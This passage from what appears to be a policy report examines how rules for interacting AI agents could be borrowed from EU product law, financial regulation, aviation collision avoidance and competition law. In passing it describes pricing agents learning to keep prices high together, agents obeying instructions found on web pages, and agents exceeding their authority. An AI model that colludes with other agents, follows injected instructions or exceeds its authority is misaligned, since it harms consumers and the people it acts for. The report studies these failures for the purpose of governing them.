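Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four mechanisms in the antismoking laws of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. Larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes similar mechanisms between countries, where expert communities and international organisations also influence which policies look like progress.

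The mechanism matters because learning is the most likely of the four to lead to a good policy. A government that merely imitates another may adopt a rule that does not suit it. But learning requires evidence of results. Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn by how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the policy. That measure was reasonable for smoking bans, which cities rarely repealed and which health researchers had found effective. It would be a poor measure for rules about interacting AI agents. No government has had such rules long enough to know whether they prevent harm, so a government that copies one now can learn how it was drafted but little about whether it works.

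### Does a rule survive the move?

According to *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und -transformation*, the comparative lawyers Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson introduced the metaphor of a "legal transplant" at almost the same time in 1974. They drew very different lessons from it.

*Legal Transplants* (Watson, 1974) challenged the belief that a society's laws are closely connected to its way of life. Its main evidence was the long history of European countries adopting Roman law, despite their great differences from each other and from Rome. According to the summary of Watson's argument in *Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998), lawyers like to borrow because they have to argue from precedent and authority, and a foreign rule supplies both.

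Watson's history shows that borrowing is common, but a country can adopt a rule that then achieves little. Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, was more concerned with that risk. He compared some legal rules to a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another of the same kind, and others to a kidney, which a new body may reject. Most rules fall somewhere in between. He placed rules on international shipping near the carburettor end, and even divorce law had moved from Australia and New Zealand to England with surprising ease. He argued that the distribution of power had replaced climate and custom as the main obstacle. A country borrowing a rule should ask who supports it where it comes from, and whether organised groups in the new country would accept it.

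Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed heavily from US labour law. The Act treated agreements between unions and employers as contracts. In the United States, such agreements were usually formal documents for a single plant, so a court could interpret them, but British agreements were often loosely worded and part of continuous bargaining. The Act also let a court decide which union an employer had to recognise. An independent commission makes that decision in the United States, but Kahn-Freund argued that in Britain it belonged to ministers who answer to Parliament.

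Parliament repealed the Act in 1974, after he had predicted its failure. The repeal supports his warning about organised groups, since the unions had fought the Act and a new Labour government had promised to end it. It is weaker evidence about whether the courts could eventually have made the American rules work.

A rule can also lose its strongest remedy when another country borrows it. Under the German law that influenced the 1971 Act, a worker who won a claim for unfair dismissal could usually keep the job. The British Act offered only compensation up to a limit, because English courts traditionally refused to enforce employment contracts against either side.

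Teubner argues that a moved rule acts as a "legal irritant", which unsettles the law around it and takes on a new meaning, rather than being simply accepted or rejected. His example is a 1993 EU directive that made Britain judge consumer contracts partly by "good faith", a principle that British courts had called unworkable. He expected British good faith to develop differently from the continental kind because business works differently in the two economies. A directive meant to unify European law would then create new differences. Because this was a prediction, his article is more useful as an explanation of how such a change could happen than as evidence that it did.

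The meaning of "provider" in the AI Act shifts in a similar way. The provider corresponds to the manufacturer in product law, the party that designed the item and knows how it works. But the employer in the hiring example may become the provider of a combination of agents it did not design. In that case, the law still identifies one responsible party, but that party lacks the manufacturer's knowledge.

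### The Brussels effect

The EU can also spread its rules without persuading another government. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A foreign company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and following them everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining two versions of its product. According to Bradford, the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to make in different versions for different markets. Companies that already comply may then lobby their own governments to adopt the same rules, so that their competitors bear the same costs.

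Suppose an AI company already meets an EU rule in Europe, and following the rule everywhere else would cost €3 million a year. If maintaining a separate European version costs €1 million a year, the company will keep two versions. If a separate version would require training a second model for €50 million, the company will probably sell the European version everywhere.

Researchers disagree about whether companies will apply the AI Act's requirements outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports both arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easy to split by market, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the EU's paperwork only in Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice will follow its safety measures worldwide, because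 those measures apply to the model itself.

Companies divide privacy compliance by region too, although Christoph contrasts AI with data protection, where companies supposedly rebuilt their systems once and for all. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) measured 525 popular websites and found 50.5% fewer connections to trackers for visitors from Germany or Spain than for visitors from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country. The study calls this a moderate Brussels effect, with many sites protecting only visitors from the EU.

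The same division could apply to AI agents. A company could easily show the notice "you are dealing with an AI" only to European users. Training a model to ignore instructions from unverified agents would be harder to limit to one market. Logs would be a particular problem because deals can cross borders. If a French buyer's agent keeps full records and a Texan seller's agent keeps none, an investigator has only one side's record of the negotiation.

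### Who is copying the AI Act?

Some companies outside the EU are paying attention to the AI Act. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the Act in their public disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. That figure is a share of the companies citing the Act, not of all foreign companies, and it doesn't show whether they follow the Act everywhere they operate. The analysis describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based". The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some companies have challenged EU rules in court or made separate versions of their products for Europe. This mixed evidence fits the forecast of a limited Brussels effect in Brookings' earlier *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

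Few governments have copied the whole Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the US think tank CEPA, identified Peru as the clearest imitator and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Analysts it cites doubt that Peru has the oversight to make its laws work. South Korea has adapted the Act more than copied it. Its law has extra duties for "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the Act's high-risk systems, but emphasizes innovation more and omits some of the Act's stricter requirements.

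The most detailed study, by Schwab and colleagues, examines individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which had a developer of the most capable models at the end of July 2026. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. The paper is a working draft and counts provisions without measuring their results, but the pattern resembles what happened to unfair dismissal in Britain, in that governments have adopted rules on similar topics without much of the legal force.

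Institutions partly explain the difference. Four in five of the public bodies in the study had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, so they impose duties on the parties they already supervised, such as platforms, purchasers and regulated firms, instead of on model developers. If a bank's agent causes an incident when interacting with another company's agent, the bank might have to report it to the financial supervisor while the other company has no similar duty. These uneven duties could leave one side of an incident between agents unreported.

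US states have mostly taken a different approach. California's SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the AI Act. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the two laws and found similar gaps. Neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Many failures among agents consist of such incidents, so a country that copied either law would have the same gap.

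The federal government has tried to stop states from going further. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Earlier, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Shipan and Volden would call the order an attempt at coercion. They describe a similar contest over smoking, in which the tobacco industry promoted state laws that prevented cities from passing stricter ones.

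The Act may still be useful to governments that don't copy it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, compares the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators respond to each other more cooperatively. Experimentalist governance would suit rules on interacting agents because nobody yet knows which rules are best. It would work only if governments tried different rules and published the results.

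### How an analogy chooses the remedy

When a rule moves from one technology to another, the courts and regulators may stay the same, but somebody has to decide what the new technology resembles. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and describes what each leads policymakers to notice. The table applies four of them to the burst pipe case, in which a heating agent mistook an average temperature for the overnight low.

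| AI as | What policymakers tend to notice | Question about the flood |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Buying decisions and product safety | Which company sold a defective agent? |
| An agent | Incentives, delegation and harmful interactions | Who gave the heating agent control, and on what terms? |
| A technology base | Errors that pass into everything built on it | Did the agents share a faulty model? |
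| A complex adaptive system | Emergent effects and critical thresholds | Why did nothing catch the mismatch between the agents? |

Each question suggests a different remedy. Someone who sees a defective product will want a recall or better testing before sale, while someone who sees a complex system may want a common format for temperature data, which would help even if no product were defective.

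An analogy influences this choice but doesn't fully determine it. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The second group gave more support to remedies similar to public health measures, such as addressing causes, but most of them still preferred stronger law enforcement.

An analogy between technologies can also fail because one important step doesn't carry over. In computer security, researchers often publish a weakness so that software companies can fix it, and some people have used this practice to argue for publishing AI research that others could misuse. But publishing protects people only if somebody can act on the information in time. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the social weaknesses AI can exploit may be expensive or impossible to fix, so publishing might help attackers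 more than defenders.

### The AI Act's origin in product safety

The European Commission chose the product analogy partly because the EU's powers are limited. The EU can legislate only in areas where its member states have allowed it to, and they have not given it a general power to protect fundamental rights. But it can harmonise rules for the single market, and it has decades of experience doing so through product safety.

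EU product law usually works in five steps:

1. A law sets general safety requirements.
2. European standards bodies turn these into technical specifications.
3. The manufacturer checks that its product meets the requirements. This is called conformity assessment, and an outside body takes part only for some products.
4. The manufacturer signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which allows it to sell the product throughout the EU.
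5. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order their withdrawal.

The AI Act uses the same steps for high-risk systems, with a provider in place of the manufacturer. Each step works best for a finished item with a known use. A manufacturer of electric kettles knows that people will boil water in them, and it uses this intended purpose to decide which dangers to test for. It can assess a kettle without considering how many others are in the same kitchen. It also controls the design, so it alone signs the declaration.

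This explains much of the Act's focus on single systems. Product law usually assesses risk by combining the likelihood and severity of a harm. A kettle manufacturer can estimate both from its own product. For an AI agent, both can depend on which other agents it deals with, so its provider cannot estimate them from the agent alone. The method also tends to overlook harm that accumulates from many small effects.

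The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by their intended purpose. This was difficult to apply to large language models, because a model that can write code, answer customers and assess loans has no single purpose. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024, but even these rules give each provider duties only for its own model.

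Product law can deal with interactions between products, though. EU rules on electromagnetic compatibility require electrical equipment to limit the interference it causes and withstand the interference it is likely to meet. A laboratory can test one device at a time because engineers understand how interference spreads and can measure it on a common scale. A limit on how often an agent passes on errors would be similar, but there is no agreed scale for measuring one AI agent's effect on another. The Act's origin in product law therefore made a focus on single systems likely but not inevitable.

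### A test for borrowed rules

Taken together, the work on transplants and analogies suggests four questions to ask before borrowing a rule:

1. Does harm arise in the same way in the new setting?
2. Is there a party that is able to comply?
3. Can a regulator observe whether that party has complied?
4. Does the new setting change at a similar pace?

Asking about harm helps avoid a misleading analogy. The questions about compliance and observation come from Kahn-Freund's concern with institutions. The pace of change matters because a rule written for a stable design may rely on information that soon goes out of date.

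Testing before sale transfers well to faults inside one AI agent and poorly to failures between agents that belong to different companies. Most of what makes a kettle dangerous, such as a loose wire, is already there when it leaves the factory. Similarly, a test before release can reveal that an agent skips its final check or obeys any instruction it finds on a web page. But the price that sellers' agents settle on can change with the number of sellers, so a result from the provider's laboratory may not hold in the market.

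Whether anyone can comply depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs three agents of its own can test them together before using them. The company that buys laptops can test only against simulated sellers. If a rule accepted those simulations as a test, the word "test" would change its meaning, much as Teubner expected "good faith" to, because the company would be examining its own guess about the seller.

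An inspector can buy a kettle in a shop and test it without the manufacturer's help, and could test an AI company's agent by opening an account. But an inspector can't buy the combination of a purchasing agent, a search agent and a seller's agent, because it exists only while the three are interacting. The evidence of what happened is in the logs of several companies.

A manufacturer may sell the same kettle for years, but a group of AI agents can change every few days. Suppose ten agents work together and each receives an update about once every 30 days, at random times. On average, some part of the group changes every three days. Four or five updates would arrive during a two-week joint test, and the chance of none arriving is only about 1%, so the testers would almost certainly end with a different group from the one they started with. A company that runs all ten agents could postpone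 its updates until the test is over, but if ten companies run one agent each, none of them can make the others wait.

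## What do finance, aviation and competition law teach about regulating interactions?

Besides product law, governments can also borrow rules from stock markets, air traffic and ordinary commerce. All three fields have rules about what passes between participants, because participants have caused harm together even when each behaved sensibly. Some of these rules are decades old, so a government can study their results as well as their wording. The four questions about harm, compliance, observation and pace apply to them too.

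### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Almost five months later, the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the results of their joint investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* reports that at 2:32 pm the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows an index of large US companies, and the firm was selling to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

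The rule makes the program sell more when trading volume rises. A busy market can usually absorb a larger sale, but volume also includes trades between middlemen. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them to one another. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the trading firms pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A test of the program on past market data would have missed this feedback loop, because past data do not change in response to the program's sales.

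*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences then spread the fall to other markets within minutes. Many firms' systems stopped trading because prices looked wrong. That protected each firm but left few buyers, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. The E-mini stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading in it for five seconds.

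People who read the same report disagreed about the cause. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", while a columnist in WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* was disappointed that regulators had traced the crash to a single trade. The sale was unusually fast, since an earlier one of the same size had taken Waddell & Reed more than five hours. But the program had sold fewer than half its contracts when the price hit its low, and it kept selling as the price recovered. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but his plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash.

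A court would need to resolve this dispute before dividing the blame, but the exchange did not need to know the cause to halt trading.

### Pauses, tests and labels

US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010 and later replaced them with price bands. Exchanges now refuse trades too far from a share's recent average price, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The whole market also stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

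Trading halts have had mixed results. Trading resumed in an orderly way after the halts of 2020, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. On 24 August 2015, pauses for individual securities took effect nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the paused shares. Economists also describe a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell as prices near a limit because they fear being unable to sell later.

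A marketplace for AI agents could adopt price bands fairly easily. Price bands would have stopped the two bots that priced a biology textbook at $24 million, but they would do little about sellers' agents that raise prices slowly and keep them high, because each new price would be close to the last. A pause also requires someone who can stop all the agents at once. A marketplace can do this, but nobody can when agents meet on the open web.

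Regulators also placed new duties on each trading firm. Since January 2018, EU law has required firms to test their trading algorithms, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and label each order with the algorithm responsible for it. Exchanges must provide test environments. In the United States, a rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. That rule did not prevent Knight Capital from losing more than $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

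Knight's failure began inside one firm, where better testing could have found it. The Flash Crash is closer to the problem of AI agents. An exchange's test environment is less useful for finding that kind of failure, because it can reproduce the format of rivals' orders more easily than their reactions. Each firm assigns its own codes for the EU's labels, so the labels do not show when two firms use the same vendor's software. If identifiers for AI agents worked the same way, they would help investigators find the responsible company but not detect a monoculture.

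### Fourteen years to build a shared record

In 2010, no regulator could easily follow an order from one exchange to another. The existing data sources used different formats and often lacked common fields, so combining them was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail 20 days after that year's flash crash.

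The audit trail links records in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". Every broker or exchange that handles an order reports it with an identifier, and a central database uses the identifiers to join the reports into one history, from the first instruction to the sale or cancellation. This would suit a chain of AI agents. If the purchasing agent, the search agent and the seller's agent each reported what they received and passed on, an investigator could see where an old laptop price entered the negotiation. The record must include failed attempts as well as completed deals. An older SEC system contains only completed trades, so investigators cannot use it to find a trader who places orders and cancels them to mislead others.

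The audit trail took more than a decade to build. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete. The SEC had estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

Much of the increase came from volume. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. The original estimates imply a cost of about $3.80 per million records, compared with about $1.60 when the 2025 budget is divided by the 2024 volume. The total cost therefore more than quadrupled even though each record became cheaper. The total cost of logging AI agents' messages could rise in the same way, because software can send more messages at almost no cost to its owner.

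The SEC also narrowed the record to protect privacy. After several exemptions, it stopped collecting customers' names, addresses and birth years, so an investigator must now request them separately from brokers. Personal details would be harder to remove from agents' messages, since they can appear anywhere in the text.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement for the Consolidated Audit Trail but left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). One of the court's reasons was that the exchanges could pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of the budget (National Law Review, 2025). An interim arrangement splits the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts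 Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins now plans to rescind the 2012 rule and restructure the system, according to Roland (2026) in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*. The agency may fund and run the database itself, though Accounting Today expects no change before late 2027. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, supports the SEC taking over the database in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, but its members would save money if that happened.

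The audit trail works well for observation because regulators can examine activity across firms, but it was slow to introduce. A format for agents' messages that took 14 years to introduce would probably describe software no longer in use.

### From each bank to the whole system

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, which leaves capital of 5 to absorb losses, and the rules require capital of at least 5% of assets. If the assets lose 1 in value, capital falls to 4, which is enough for assets of only 80. The bank must sell assets worth 19 and repay debt. This is prudent for one bank, but if twenty banks hold the same assets and all sell, the price falls further, which reduces every bank's capital again and forces more sales.

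Governments kept supervising individual banks and added bodies to monitor the financial system as a whole, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States and the European Systemic Risk Board. International standards now require extra capital from banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. Connections to other financial firms make up a fifth of the score that identifies these banks.

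Bank regulators collect data on the connections between banks and then give each bank a requirement that it can meet alone. This is a useful precedent for a duty of care between AI agents, whose providers may not know how many others rely on the agents' output.

The Bank of England has also tried a form of joint test. In an exercise that ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to the same market shock. The Bank combined the answers and asked the firms to respond again in light of the results. It found that some funds expected to borrow money that banks did not intend to lend, even though each firm's plan could have looked reasonable on its own.

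It is hard to tell how much safer these changes have made the system. Large banks withstood the market turmoil of March 2020, but central banks were intervening heavily. In 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. Several banks had financed its bets on the same few shares, and each knew mainly about the part it had financed. Regulators responsible for system-wide risk had concentrated on banks and had much less information about firms like Archegos.

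What finance, aviation and competition law teach about how harm arises applies well to AI agents that share a model or react to the same signal. But regulators' power to collect information doesn't carry over to AI agents. A bank supervisor has a list of banks and can demand their records, while no authority has a list of deployed agents.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Aviation already uses machines that coordinate to avoid harm. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) communicates by radio with equipment on nearby aircraft and operates independently of air traffic control. It first warns the crew of traffic and, if the danger continues, issues a "resolution advisory", such as an order to climb. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend.

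On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU).

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
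|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
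| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either safeguard could have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. With TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended, and with only the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

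The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes before the collision could not reach him. He also had no automatic way to learn what instructions the crews had received from TCAS.

The BFU also found fault with the rules. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to the pilot Albright, US rules did give TCAS priority. Albright also describes an earlier near miss in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people came within 35 feet of each other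 after a controller contradicted TCAS.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Guidance from the airline association IATA, based on ICAO's provisions, now includes this rule and requires crews to inform the controller immediately. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its orders when one aircraft does not follow them.

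### Do pilots follow the rule?

Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, examined radar data covering nine million flight hours. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots followed only 38% of advisories and in 58% of cases did too little or flew the opposite way.

The 38% figure understates how many pilots tried to comply. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a later edition of the study, allows pilots five seconds to react. A level aircraft then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who does everything correctly can take 8.1 seconds and fail a check made after eight. Results for some types of order improved after 12 seconds, but many pilots still failed to correctly follow orders to climb or descend.

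Pilots themselves report higher compliance. In *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey by Eurocontrol and IATA, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported that they had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. When crews followed the advisories correctly, the aircraft passed further apart. The rule therefore seems to improve safety when pilots follow it, but putting it in writing did not ensure that they did. In 84% of the encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft received an advisory, so the data contain relatively few tests of coordination between two crews.

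Software could follow such a rule more reliably than people. Airbus already offers an autopilot function that helps crews fly the ordered manoeuvre. But an AI agent that always obeys a stop order would also obey a forged one, so a priority rule for agents needs a secure way to identify who gave the order.

The aviation model fits miscoordination best. Two crews both want to avoid a collision, and they have so few useful responses that a machine can choose a compatible pair. Two sellers' agents have no such shared aim, and no instruction like "climb" would make them compete. Aviation's more general lesson is that every participant needs the same rule about which instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. For example, a marketplace might tell an agent to pause while its principal tells it to complete a purchase.

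### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Competition law has dealt with harmful interaction for longer than financial or aviation regulation, but it usually requires evidence of coordination between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement. Neither law prevents a shop from raising its price after seeing a rival do so.

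The legal scholar Donald Turner defended this limit in 1962. He argued that a seller in a small market cannot sensibly ignore its rivals, so a court that banned sellers from responding to each other would have to tell them to act irrationally or set their prices for them. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers keep prices high by choice, so the law could treat this as a kind of agreement. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

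Pricing software makes the limit matter more. Tacit collusion used to require a few firms that watched one another closely, and software can watch every rival all day. The law's answer depends on how the coordination happens:

| How prices become coordinated | Example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, and software carries out the agreement | In 2015 an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices this way | Illegal |
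| Competitors use one company's software | Landlords receive rent recommendations from RealPage | Depends on what they share and what they have agreed |
| Each seller's own agent learns to keep prices high | The two laptop sellers | Usually legal without further evidence of coordination |

### RealPage and the new state laws

The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in August 2024. The complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, alleged that competing landlords agreed to share confidential information about rents and leases, which RealPage used to recommend prices to them. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the software also had features that limited rent decreases. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025) describes the lawsuit as one of the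 first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

RealPage settled with the DOJ in November 2025, agreeing not to use competitors' confidential data when its software calculates a rent and not to train its models on data from active leases. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* notes that the terms treat these two uses separately. This matters for AI because a model can retain patterns from its training data after it loses access to that data. According to Rico (2025), RealPage also accepted a monitor for three years and agreed to help with the case against landlords, but paid no damages. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that a court had approved the deal by May 2026.

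It is too early to measure the effect on rents. The law firm Taft tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can continue mostly as before. Critics quoted by Common Dreams object that firms can fix prices with public data too. This objection is serious for AI agents, because the language models that kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiments saw only their own results and their rivals' prices. A ban on confidential data would not have affected them.

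California and New York have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, public or confidential. It also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at an early stage, though plaintiffs must still connect the software to an agreement or to coercion. New York's law, which covers only rented homes, treats landlords as parties to an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from software that combines several landlords' data.

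Both laws work best when sellers use the same product. They would not clearly apply to two sellers whose separately built agents respond to each other. Where neither law applies, even a shared product may not be enough to make sellers liable. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels.

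A European case suggests how competition law might treat a message between AI agents. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose operator told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The court held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they distanced themselves, for instance by objecting publicly or reporting it. If only an AI agent reads such a message, a court would have to decide whether the agent's principal knew of it.

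British law offers a way around the agreement requirement, because the competition authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies even if no firm has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor found that cement producers were coordinating without an explicit agreement. It ordered one producer to sell a plant to create a new competitor, restricted letters announcing price rises, and delayed the publication of sales data. These remedies changed the conditions under which the firms interacted, and the authority did not have to prove which firm began the coordination.

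Of the precedents here, market investigations fit pricing agents most closely. They address the same harm, and investigators can observe prices directly. Their remedies are also plausible for software, since moving from three sellers to five nearly eliminated the excess price in Keppo and colleagues' simulations. But a market investigation takes more than a year, and the sellers may have replaced their agents several times by then.

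### Licensed members and open networks

These systems depend on institutions that most AI agents do not have. A broker needs a licence to trade on an exchange, and the exchange can suspend a broker. Airliners carry certified equipment, and their pilots have passed tests. Exchanges and air traffic control also stand between the parties, so they can see what happens and stop it. Messages have a fixed form. An order gives a price and a quantity, and a TCAS unit selects from a short list of manoeuvres. An AI agent, however, can negotiate with a stranger in ordinary language, and the two sides may understand even the word "stable" differently.

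Federated governance can supply some of these institutions. A marketplace can admit only registered agents, require a standard format for offers and halt trading when prices move outside a set range. It would resemble a small exchange, and many of the financial rules would fit. But the marketplace would have a commercial reason to keep busy agents on its platform, so someone else might need to check how it used these powers.

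Shipping is a better comparison for open environments, because no controller directs ships on the high seas. Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed, and follow common rules to avoid collisions. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) propose borrowing from this system by giving AI agents similar identifiers and listing AI models in public registries. They acknowledge that the sea is a simpler setting. Ships are also expensive, visible and registered in a country, whereas a user can start a thousand copies of an agent and delete them the same day.

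Much of the older law already applies to AI agents that trade on financial markets. EU law defines algorithmic trading by what the software does, such as setting the price or timing of an order with little human involvement, so the definition can cover a language model. The US rule on pre-trade checks applies to the broker, whatever software produced the order. Financial regulators have also begun to discuss agents specifically. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take the same positions and make a market shock worse. The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, created no new duties but raised concerns about agents that exceed their authority and about actions that are hard to audit.

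These powers cover only the financial industry. A financial regulator can demand the records of a broker whose agent buys shares, but not those of a company whose agent buys laptops. After the attack on Hugging Face, the trade journalist Malakian (2026) asked in *AI regulation* what part industry regulators would play in closing the gaps.

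## What would rules for the network itself look like?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that most work on AI safety tries to improve each agent, and that developers should also build "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with each other and with the rest of the world. The paper compares improving each agent to driver training, which changes how each person drives, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which shape what happens when drivers meet.

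The overpriced laptops can show how rules for the network might work. Suppose the forty laptops should cost $1,000 each, and the company gives its purchasing agent a $50,000 limit. The other firm's search agent supplies a three-month-old price of $1,200, so the company pays $48,000, which is $8,000 too much. All three agents interact through an online marketplace that sets the terms.

### Three proposals

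In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a Paris workshop that it held with the Brookings Institution. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises its five areas for action:

- Identify: create standard agent identifiers and registries of models.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including under conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
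- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
- Report: find and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward careful behaviour.

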